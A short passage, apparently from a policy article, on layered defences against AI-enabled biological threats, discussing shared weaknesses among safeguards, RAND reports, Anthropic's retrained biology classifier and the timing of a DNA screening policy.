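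Layers of defence also add less protection if they share a weakness. If three independent safeguards each stop half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight gets past all of them. But if all three rely on the attacker looking suspicious, an attacker at a respectable laboratory might get past every one. Two safeguards that fail for different reasons may therefore protect people better than five that share a weakness, so knowing how safeguards could fail is more useful than counting them. Another RAND publication, Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues' *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, describes a workshop whose participants identified the dependencies, possible failures and trade-offs of different measures.

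Timing also affects the choice. Anthropic rewrote and retrained its biology classifier within weeks, while the new DNA policy won't take full effect until October 2027. RAND's hardest measures would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. For the next few years, stopping less skilled attackers will therefore depend heavily on AI companies' own safeguards, even where a check on materials would be more dependable.
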